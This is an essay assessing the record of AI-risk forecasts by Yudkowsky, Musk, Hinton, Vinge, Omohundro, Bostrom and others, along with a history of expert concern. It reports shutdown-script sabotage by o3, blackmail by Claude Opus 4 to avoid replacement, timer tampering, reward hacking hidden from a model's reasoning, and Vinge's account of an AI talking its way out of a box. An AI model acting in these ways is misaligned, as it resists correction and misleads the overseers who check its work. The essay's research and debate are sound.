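Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the essay containing the nanotechnology forecast. By nanotechnology he meant machines that can build things atom by atom. As evidence that they were close, he noted that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and that scientists had recently used a fine probe to bond single atoms together. He had seen a graph that put nanotechnology at around 2035, and believed that Eric Drexler, who had made the idea famous, now expected it in about 2013. "My own guess would be no later than 2010," he wrote. He thought that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first.

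Garfinkel understands this fear to have been a large part of the reason for founding the institute, since its founders thought that only a friendly superintelligence could manage nanotechnology in time. That changes how the admission in the introduction reads. In 2000, Yudkowsky already believed that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he wanted to build a superintelligence to prevent it.

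Under the book's distinction, the nanotechnology forecast combines a hard call that failed with an easy call that remains untested because the technology never came. Nanotechnology returns in the 2025 book in a story about how a takeover might happen, but this time an AI called Sable invents it. Collier calls the story's tiny molecular machines "the Yudkowsky classic", and Kraus doubts that even a moderately superhuman system would find them easy to invent. Presented this way, the idea cannot be faulted for missing a deadline. Kraus also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares cite aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets as things that once seemed unattainable but that physics permitted. By contrast, Yudkowsky thought physics permitted nanotechnology, and it looked close, but it did not arrive.

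Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute were just as confident in their plans for building an AI. In 2001 the institute was promoting a programming language called Flare, and the documentation promised that it could solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". A long-time reader of Yudkowsky, defending him against the audit, recalled finding Flare ludicrous even then and said that almost nobody had worked on it. If so, Flare is evidence of bold promises more than of wasted years. Yudkowsky also wrote two long designs for a general mind. By 2005 he seems to have thought that an improved version of the second would let a very small, brilliant team at the institute create AGI.

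This makes the book's account a little too simple. If Yudkowsky judged the problem hard in 2003 and still hoped in 2005 to build AGI with a handful of people, he did not abandon the project after changing his mind. He may have thought that a careful team should build AGI first, a consistent position close to the one Altman's 2015 posts implied. Garfinkel concedes that he had not properly read either of the two designs. He knows of no later work that builds on them, so he suspects they failed, which is a reasonable but indirect test.

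### The debate with Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about "takeoff", AI's rise from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky pictured takeoff as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would add some deep new insights to published work and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, setting off an intelligence explosion. He argued that the information in a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated next to an operating system, and that a small difference in design separates people from chimpanzees, who do no science. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning what a system knows.

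Garfinkel makes Yudkowsky sound more extreme than he was on one point. Garfinkel writes in the main text that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10²⁰) in not much more than a week. In the full quotation, which is in a footnote, Yudkowsky replied that this "doesn't sound right", except for the last stretch after an AI had nanotechnology, and allowed "some number of years" to bring the AI to the critical point. The forecast is still remarkable, as Garfinkel says, but his summary leaves out the slow first phase.

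Yudkowsky has claimed, with some justification, that he "came off better than Robin Hanson", given how history went. Hanson had praised Cyc, a long-running project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky has also argued that gradualists such as Hanson were surprised by the speed of DeepMind's success at Go. His defenders add that a few simple designs now do well in many fields, which is closer to his view than to Hanson's picture of separate tools for separate jobs. Garfinkel accepts that some of Yudkowsky's views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

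But Hanson was clearly closer on the role of computing power, and MIRI now says so in effect. Bourgon told the Senate that computing power was "the main difficult-to-obtain ingredient" behind the explosive growth of AI, and for that reason he asked Congress for a registry of advanced chips. In the book, according to Collier, Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies now use tens of thousands to train a leading model. The very low limit suggests that they still fear a small project could build a dangerous AI, but monitoring chips would make little sense if insight were all that mattered.

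### The audit and the replies

Garfinkel wrote his audit after the "death with dignity" post had frightened people he knew of. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. But he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

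He headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a full survey "would surely give a more positive impression". When he posted a link to the audit on LessWrong, a reader asked why he had published something he knew to be misleading. He replied that selecting failures is normally bad practice, but fair when a person already enjoys great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. That defence works if the aim is to refute the belief that Yudkowsky has an outstanding record, but not if the aim is to judge how reliable he is, because almost anyone who has published forecasts for twenty years will have some bad ones.

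Another reader imagined hiring an investigator to find every bad thing a famously good woman had done, and argued that if the list was shorter than expected, we should think better of her. Someone else remarked that the clearest failures on Garfinkel's list were well over a decade old. In probably the most useful comment in the thread, a third person replied that this is reassuring only if Yudkowsky has made many checkable predictions since then.

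Other replies concerned Yudkowsky's youth and his own disavowals. One compared the nanotechnology essay to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that most twenty-year-olds do not decide that a technology will kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working on the problem. He also thought it relevant that the old belief was so similar to the new one. This seems right, though the point becomes somewhat weaker with each year between the two beliefs.

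Yudkowsky has openly disowned his early work in general terms, and one defender said that he had done so dozens of times. He also mocked it in a satirical dialogue, which quoted "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted "nanowar, before 2015", and had another character diagnose a deep flaw in the young man. Garfinkel complained that, as far as he could tell, when Yudkowsky wrote seriously about his early mistakes, he explained why he had been slow to see that alignment was hard but did not discuss his habit of making dramatic forecasts with too much confidence.

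The book's introduction follows the same pattern. The mistake the authors admit is that Yudkowsky once worried too little about AI. Admitting it strengthens their present warning, because it shows that he argued himself out of his own ambition. His forecasts of 1999 and 2001 would weaken the warning, because they show him worrying too much or too soon.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the audit on different grounds. He wrote that someone who breaks new ground will inevitably have a mixed record, and that people without a mixed record have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still give considerable weight to his general outlook. Ngo thought that which ideas to take seriously mattered much more than exact probabilities.

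Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that probabilities matter a great deal to anyone making decisions now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent. If that were right, AI would kill everyone in all but one future in 10,000, so preventing an engineered plague that could wipe out humanity would be worth only a 10,000th as much as it would be without that risk. At Shah's own estimate of below 50 per cent, that work would lose less than half its value.

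Shah's argument is the stronger one for lawmakers. Ngo's approach suits a researcher choosing what to investigate, and Yudkowsky was early to an idea that many people now take seriously. But the book calls for governments to shut down a whole field of research worldwide. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent will weigh the losses from a shutdown quite differently from someone who puts it at 99, and we can't tell which figure is right from how early Yudkowsky was to worry.

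After the discussion, Garfinkel thought he should have better supported his main conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He also thought he should have explained how he found his examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read many old papers and mailing lists. He had become less sure about one item, on Yudkowsky's use of a theorem about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI would behave. He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky has a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

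### What the reviewers missed in the book

Reviewers paid less attention to the dates in the old predictions than to the near disappearance of an old argument, that AI takeoff would be sudden. Collier, who shares the worry about superintelligence and calls herself a rationalist like the authors, found that the book gives sudden takeoff two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. She thinks the book depends on it. The authors argue that humanity "only gets one shot" at aligning a superintelligence. That claim is most plausible if the dangerous system is so unlike its predecessors that experience with them is useless. If AI improves step by step, researchers can learn from the weaker systems.

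Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) handled this differently. It began with the possibility of an intelligence explosion and spent two chapters on a fast takeoff and the decisive advantage it might bring, before turning to the goals such a machine might have. Readers who disagreed could at least see what the conclusion depended on.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and he and Soares seem to mean it. Their *Resources for Introduction*, the opening page of the online supplement that MIRI's staff assembled, says that the book stands on its own and covers "the entire core argument". Elsewhere in the supplement, they compare AIs to dragons that people are trying to enslave. In their comparison, the dragons will one day look at each other, nod and roast their owners, whether they grow up quickly or slowly.

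The comparison shows that slow growth doesn't guarantee safety, but slow growth could still help, because an owner who raises dragons over many years has time to notice which ones bite. Kraus, who is undecided about the risk, thinks the book doesn't make clear why its authors expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everybody. In the story of Sable, the jump comes from a new technique that lets an AI become much cleverer by running on more chips at once. An argument for this sudden takeoff would have been more useful than a story in which it happens.

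Collier also mentions Yudkowsky's more specific prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. By September 2025, she wrote, it had spent plenty of time there. A few years may still be short on the scale of history, but they have given researchers time to study systems in that range, and the argument about having only one shot depends on researchers not having that time.

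Collier's most serious charge is that the authors have kept the same conclusion while changing their reasons for it, and she calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he argued that its values would change drastically as it improved itself. In the book, one of the main reasons to expect alien values is that engineers "grow" modern AI through training and can't write values into it. If the danger is the same under both methods, the way engineers build today's systems is not much of a reason for alarm, and Collier asks why the authors spend so long on it.

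The AI company Mechanize went further in an essay that S.K., a critic of the company's position, reposted with notes. Mechanize has an obvious interest, since the essay begins by saying that the company's critics expect its work to destroy the world. It points out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or expect systems as capable as today's to be fairly easy to make friendly. It also calls their theory unfalsifiable, complaining that the two men have always found it compatible with whatever happened.

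This criticism is not quite fair, because the supplement does contain claims about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion, and write that these are "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Mechanize answers that these behaviours are all too human. S.K. responds by pointing to GPT-4o's strange fixation on spirals, which is harder to explain as something learned from people. S.K. also argues that the lack of AI plots proves little when no existing model could carry one out.

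Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Bad behaviour reasonably counts for more than good, since it occurs despite that training. But the same reasoning can be used to dismiss any amount of good behaviour. Mechanize compares it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

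The problem had already come up in an online exchange between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to change the world more gradually. Christiano offered to bet on "literally anything at all" and suggested trends in AI spending and profits. Yudkowsky answered that they might well agree about the near future, because his own story looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He may be right, but ordinary years before the end are not evidence for or against such a forecast. The list in the supplement is more useful because it concerns systems that people can examine today. If the authors count blackmail by Claude Opus 4 as a success for their theory, they must accept that some other behaviour would have counted as a failure.

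## Which other earlier predictions do advocates cite, and which do they leave out?

Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to judge them on their predictions about what a superintelligence would do, not when it will arrive. Other people whose names or ideas support the case for AI risk have also made predictions, some with dates that have now passed. The table lists eight of these predictions. Its last column covers only the pause letter of March 2023, because neither later open letter cites research in footnotes.

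| Who and when | Prediction | Result | In the pause letter's footnotes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and a surprise if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open until 2030 | No |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Intelligent robots possible by 2030; machines that build things atom by atom "quite likely" within 20 years | Robots open; atomic construction wrong | No |
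| Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Goal-seeking AI will resist being switched off unless its designers prevent this (no date) | Some models did so in tests in 2025 | No |
| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | Catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence (no date) | Untested | Yes |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | Wrong | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outdo radiologists within five years, ten at most, so people should stop training them | Advice wrong; AI does part of the reading | No |
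| Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Learning systems may game their rewards (no date) | Right | No |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong on an ordinary reading | Made after the letter |

### Musk's ten years

In November 2014 Musk wrote that "something seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or ten at most (Benson, 2014, *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*). The comment appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas, and soon disappeared. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written it but said he had meant it as a private email to John Brockman, Edge's founder (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*).

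Members of the forum LessWrong copied a longer version into a thread called *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. In that version, Musk added that the leading companies recognised the danger, had "taken great steps to ensure safety", and believed they could stop bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet. He doubted that they could, but by his account they had not ignored the danger.

One member of the forum noted that "seriously dangerous" might cover anything from a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash" on the stock market to the end of the world. Musk's reference to escaping superintelligences suggests he had something large in mind, and nothing like it had happened by November 2024. He signed the pause letter about twenty months before his ten years were up, and the letter does not mention his forecast. By April 2024 he had made a new forecast, telling the head of Norway's sovereign wealth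 fund that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). At the end of 2025 AI systems did better than most people on many written tests, but they still failed at puzzles that ordinary people solve.

At about the time of his 2014 comment, Musk also called AI "our biggest existential threat" in an interview at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes a version of the interview remark, which gives no deadline. The comment, which did give one, survives mostly in news archives and forum threads. An innocent explanation is that Musk gave the interview in public and never meant to publish the comment. But the interview remark also has no deadline that could pass and prove it wrong.

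Sceptics can also be wrong about timing. One participant in the LessWrong thread dismissed fears of human-level AI as "pseudo-scientific" and said his own team expected to build a system with better-than-human performance by 2018.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton applied the same five and ten years to radiology at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job than radiologists within that time, and that people should stop training new ones, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff and hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there and found the argument compelling, says Bengio was on the stage with Hinton and nobody objected.

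The United States now has about 10 per cent more radiologists than it did then, according to an estimate that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 hospitals and clinics were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than sixty days. The growth is smaller relative to population. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, the country had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12 per cent more than in 2010, but the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. There were also a third more training places in 2025 than in 2010.

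AI learned to read many scans, but most of the programs look for a single finding in a single kind of image. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. AI tools also made imaging cheaper and faster, which helped increase the number of scans to read.

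Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. That partly defends his prediction, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. Gans thinks Hinton was within his expertise when he predicted what AI would do with images, but outside it when he gave that advice, because the need for radiologists depends on regulation, insurance and what radiologists do all day. Likewise, in testimony about catastrophe, a computer scientist's knowledge is better evidence about what AI systems will be able to do than about which law to pass.

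Hinton's advice also shows that acting early on an expert's warning is not always the cautious choice. Russell told the Senate that it is better to prepare now and find there was time to spare. But Hinton's warning was wrong, and because radiologists train for five or six years, the present shortage would be much worse if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016.

Hinton's overestimate of AI in radiology is weak evidence about extinction risk. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who gave Quiroz-Gutierrez the 10 per cent estimate, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but only if AI does not become AGI. Risk advocates are worried about AI that does become AGI. Hinton also said in 2023 that he had expected general AI to take far longer than now seemed likely.

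### Joy and Vinge

Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, named AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to the human species in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines pose a danger that bombs do not, because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one bot can become many. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would require their power to double every eighteen months for thirty years. He thought this much computing power would make an intelligent robot possible.

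Joy was further off on nanotechnology. Around 1990, physicists had persuaded him that it might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he decided that machines able to assemble things atom by atom were "quite likely within the next 20 years". They did not arrive, so his earlier opinion was more accurate. Yudkowsky made a similar error at almost the same time, and both men had read Eric Drexler, which suggests that they were relying on the same optimistic literature.

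Joy's essay also contains most of the argument that risk advocates made in 2023. He wrote that "clear warnings" had existed for years but had not been widely publicised, because "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." He went through the history of the atomic bomb and quoted Oppenheimer, as the Center for AI Safety later did. He also asked researchers to give up some lines of work. It is a little surprising that later advocates did not cite him more. They may have been put off by his nanotechnology forecast, or by the long passage about machines taking over that he quotes, with some approval, from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

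Seven years before Joy, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid giving a date that keeps moving, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

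Vinge based his window mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and admitted that the software would probably take many false starts. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Individual processors did stop getting much faster in about 2005, but chips that do many calculations at once kept the overall trend going and later made large neural networks possible. So the forecast passed Vinge's own test. Altman's May 2025 estimate of AGI by January 2029 also falls inside the window, although Altman has an interest in saying so. Vinge was less accurate about the route to superhuman intelligence, because he thought that amplifying human intelligence through better links between people and computers would be much easier than AI.

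Vinge's writing contains an argument against most of what the advocates ask for. He believed that confining a superhumanly intelligent machine was impractical. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could spend years of its own time working out "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than its rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the threat, he wrote, progress would continue, and a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good despaired for the same reason in 1998, and Altman gave it to the Senate in 2025 as a reason for light regulation.

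### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the most specific prediction about behaviour in the table. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk that March, he asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He said the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (transcript published as Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

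The basic argument is that a chess-playing robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will act to stay on, and that it will seek space, energy and matter because they help with almost any goal. Altman and Russell later made much the same argument.

Omohundro built a more elaborate theory around this, using the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The agent will travel in circles, wasting resources, and anyone who notices can exploit it. He inferred that a machine able to rewrite itself will remove all such inconsistencies, state its preferences as an explicit utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), and protect that function from change.

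In 2025 several experiments tested the short argument. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems on a computer and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority, and found that the behaviour disappeared once the prompt clearly gave the shutdown priority. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that some models still interfered when told not to.

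The DeepMind result supports Omohundro's short argument, since he had said that designers could counteract the drives. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems, but allows it when told that the shutdown matters more, behaves much as his chess robot would if its designers had taken care. The result does not support the rest of his theory, because language models are full of inconsistencies and have not turned themselves into agents with explicit utility functions.

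Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 in the same year is harder to interpret. The company placed the model in a fictional firm, where it could read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the situation so that blackmail was almost the only alternative to accepting replacement, so the result is poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, though it is reasonable evidence that a model can.

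Omohundro is also a better example than Turing of someone whose warning people rejected. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected people to say "Oh my goodness, yes" and start designing safer systems. Instead, he wrote, videos of his older lectures show audience members standing up "red in the face" and screaming at him. This is his own account, and he may have remembered the angriest listeners best. But he had published the argument, with a mechanism and a remedy, at a conference for people who wanted to build such machines, whereas hardly anyone could read Turing's talk until after Turing died.

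The argument reached the Senate without much help from Omohundro's reputation. Bostrom later defended a version of it as the "instrumental convergence thesis", according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. Russell, writing in Scientific American in 2016, replaced the chess player with a robot that disables its own off switch so that nothing can stop it from fetching the coffee. Seven years later he gave senators the same reasoning. (He introduced the coffee robot with Wiener's sentence about purposes.)

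### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, is about accidents with ordinary learning systems. Its authors worked mostly at Google and OpenAI. They used a cleaning robot to explain reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task. If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it might shut off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

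Omohundro had noticed the same problem in 2008. He said that a chess robot designed to maximize the number in its win counter may increase the number without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as the outcome they want in the world. That has turned out to be very difficult. Developers train modern systems on scores from automatic tests and human ratings, which are much more like the counter than like the outcomes themselves.

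By 2025 reward hacking was a well-known problem. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that o3 tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. OpenAI found that a model in training was cheating on coding tests and describing the cheating in its written reasoning. When the trainers penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but left that out of its reasoning. The prediction of reward hacking has the best record of any in the table, and software companies can check it themselves.

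"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would be awkward to cite in a letter about extinction. Amodei and his colleagues wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative" discussion. A reader could accept everything in the paper and conclude that reward hacking is a quality problem that engineers will fix. To infer a threat to humanity from the paper's example of a cleaning robot, the reader would also have to believe that the fixes will not keep up as systems become more capable.

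### What the letter takes from Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the only work in the table that the pause letter cites. The footnote cites the whole book, with no chapter or page, to support the claim that "extensive research" has shown profound risks to society. Bostrom was more modest, writing in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

Advocates draw most on the book's account of goals. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that very different final goals lead to the intermediate ones that Omohundro had described. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might therefore use up the Earth. Altman's 2015 post and much of Bourgon's statement closely follow this reasoning, which does not depend on how engineers build the machine.

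Other parts of the book do depend on that, and the letters leave them out. Bostrom's theory of takeoff rests on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does most of the work of improving itself, effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, it offsets the growing effort, and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion. Good's 1965 argument needs the same assumption about recalcitrance but does not state it.

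Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. The gradual improvement of chatbots since 2022 doesn't refute him, because he was describing what happens after a system reaches human level. But the relation shows what someone would have to measure to support an emergency pause, and the letter omits it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is most dated on how an AI would get its goals. He observed that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it in simpler terms, and ultimately as operations on the computer's memory. In his famous examples of failure, a machine takes such a definition literally. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a grin. Developers now first train a model on vast amounts of human writing, which gives it a workable idea of what people mean by happiness, and then use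 examples and ratings to shape what it does.

This makes the smiling example much less likely, but it does not solve the problem. Bostrom anticipated the objection that an intelligent machine would know what we meant. He answered that it might know and still not care, because its goal would be whatever we had actually given it. He also discussed goals learned from data and rewards, not only handwritten ones. It is now uncertain whether training makes a model act on what it understands. Bostrom also feared that a machine would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, which a machine would have to notice before it could deceive its testers in this way.

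At least one outdated assumption made Bostrom's *Superintelligence* too optimistic. Bostrom spent many pages on how to keep an AI in a "box", with limited channels to the outside world, and on why this might fail. AI companies have instead given their systems access to the web and sold them to millions of people. Advocates could have emphasized this contrast more.

Bostrom was careful about dates. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, and he sharply criticized forecasters in general. He wrote that two decades is "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" because it is close enough to attract attention and far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Joy's twenty-year forecast for nanotechnology fits this pattern.

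### Names and dates

Nearly all the old warnings cited in the 2023–2025 documents concern what might happen, not when. Russell's quotation from Turing, Blumenthal's from Altman and the Asilomar principle in the pause letter contain no date. Advocates therefore seem to cite warnings about the kind of danger more often than forecasts of when it will arrive, although this is based on a handful of cases and nobody has counted them systematically.

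Warnings without a date can still go uncited, however. Omohundro's paper and *Concrete Problems* set no deadlines, yet the pause letter cites neither. Fame probably matters more than the lack of a date. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, for example, represents Russell with his sentences about Turing. There is also a good reason to leave out Omohundro, since the letter presents its evidence as current research and cites newer works by Carlsmith and Ngo on why AI systems might seek power. Scholars usually cite the latest version of an argument.

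The omissions therefore do not all favour one side. Musk's ten-year prediction, Hinton's advice and Joy's warning about nanotechnology would have embarrassed the advocates, while Omohundro's robot example and the 2016 paper would have helped them considerably. The omissions do favour the advocates on timing. Old deadlines are the best available evidence of how well people in this field predict dates, and a reader who sees the warnings without them will find "within a few years" easier to believe than it should be.

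In 1993 Vinge quoted the same paragraph by Good that Aschenbrenner quoted in 2024. Vinge included Good's condition that the machine must be docile, as well as his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner left out both. The forecast still strengthened Vinge's case because the century had seven years left.

Critics are also selective. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI archives failed AI predictions, and its entry *Vernor Vinge* lists the year he made his prediction, the predicted year of arrival and the interval between them. A warning like Omohundro's, which gives no year of arrival, would be hard to enter in that form. The site marks Vinge's prediction as closed and incorrect because thirty years ran out in 2023, although he gave 2030 as his limit in the same essay.

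## Had most AI experts been warning for decades?

Most AI experts had not been warning anyone. Until about 2014, few people publicly argued that machines might take control, and many of those who did, such as Good, Vinge and Bostrom, worked outside AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose reputations gave the 2023 warnings much of their credibility, began warning publicly only that year. But researchers had known about the idea long before, and some took it seriously without saying much in public. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, about half of those who answered the question on machine takeover thought the risk was more than negligible.

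### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that "a few people" had believed machines could become more intelligent than humans, but that most had thought this was far off. He had thought so too, estimating that it was 30 to 50 years away or more. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, so he knew what his colleagues used to say. His recollection fits badly with the claim that they had been warning for decades.

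Bengio's spoken evidence to the Senate that July was similar. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he added that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton, had also changed his mind. In the version on his website, Bengio wrote that the three now believed human-level AI could come "within a few years or a couple of decades".

If Bengio was right about LeCun, both of them and Hinton shortened their forecasts for human-level AI, but only Bengio and Hinton became alarmed. Expecting AI sooner does not make it seem dangerous to someone who thinks people will control it.

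Bengio's first explanation for his earlier lack of concern was that the danger seemed distant. He gave a less comfortable one to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2023, saying that it is hard on the ego to accept that something you have worked on for decades might be very dangerous, and that he had not wanted to think about it too much. He suspected that other researchers had felt the same.

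This admission is to Bengio's credit, and it may well explain why so few experts spoke up. But it is a problem for an argument that rests on their authority. If pride kept some of the best researchers in the field from examining the danger, they made a serious error despite their eminence, and they could be making the opposite error now. Some of their colleagues still disagree, and anyone can say that these sceptics prefer not to think about the danger, but their reasons still need an answer.

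Few people changed their views at first. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, "a handful" of prominent researchers had moved their predicted dates earlier in the six months before the July hearing. A few others had warned much earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and Russell was writing about the danger by 2014.

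### A poll and a meeting in 1972

Donald Michie worked with Good as a wartime codebreaker and later ran a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. His *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. When asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

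Michie's survey is better evidence of long-standing expert concern than Turing's lecture, because it records the opinions of dozens of people in the field. The evidence is still limited, because Michie did not report how many people answered the question, and one respondent's "substantial" might have meant 5 per cent and another's 50. Takeover is also not the same as extinction. Most respondents thought that intelligent machines would enhance human culture, and few expected them soon. Respondents' estimates were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI.

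Katja Grace, who founded that group, noted in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the 1972 forecasts had not yet been proved wrong. She knew of no other survey about human-level AI for the next three decades, so anyone who says that most experts were worried or calm about the risk in the 1980s or 1990s is guessing.

Some of the researchers who were concerned in 1972 met to discuss the subject, then put it off. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, by the historian Rosamund Powell (2023), uses archives to reconstruct a conference that Michie organised that June at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. The ten men who attended, most of them AI researchers, read Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines beforehand. Their list of risks included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat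 international competition in machine intelligence, all of which governments now worry about.

Yet the group did not call for any action in its signed conclusion, and wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. John McCarthy, who had named AI, said it was "too early to speculate". Powell considers this disingenuous, because the group speculated freely and had money to lose. The mathematician James Lighthill was about to criticise British AI research, and Michie's work in particular, in a government-backed report. In April 1971 Michie had planned a conference entirely about threats, but by June 1972 its subject also included the benefits.

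The funding motive is plausible for Michie. McCarthy's caution may have been sincere, since he thought programs more intelligent than people were probably possible but would require fundamental discoveries nobody had made. Powell herself attributes his reluctance largely to optimism about what AI would do for policymaking.

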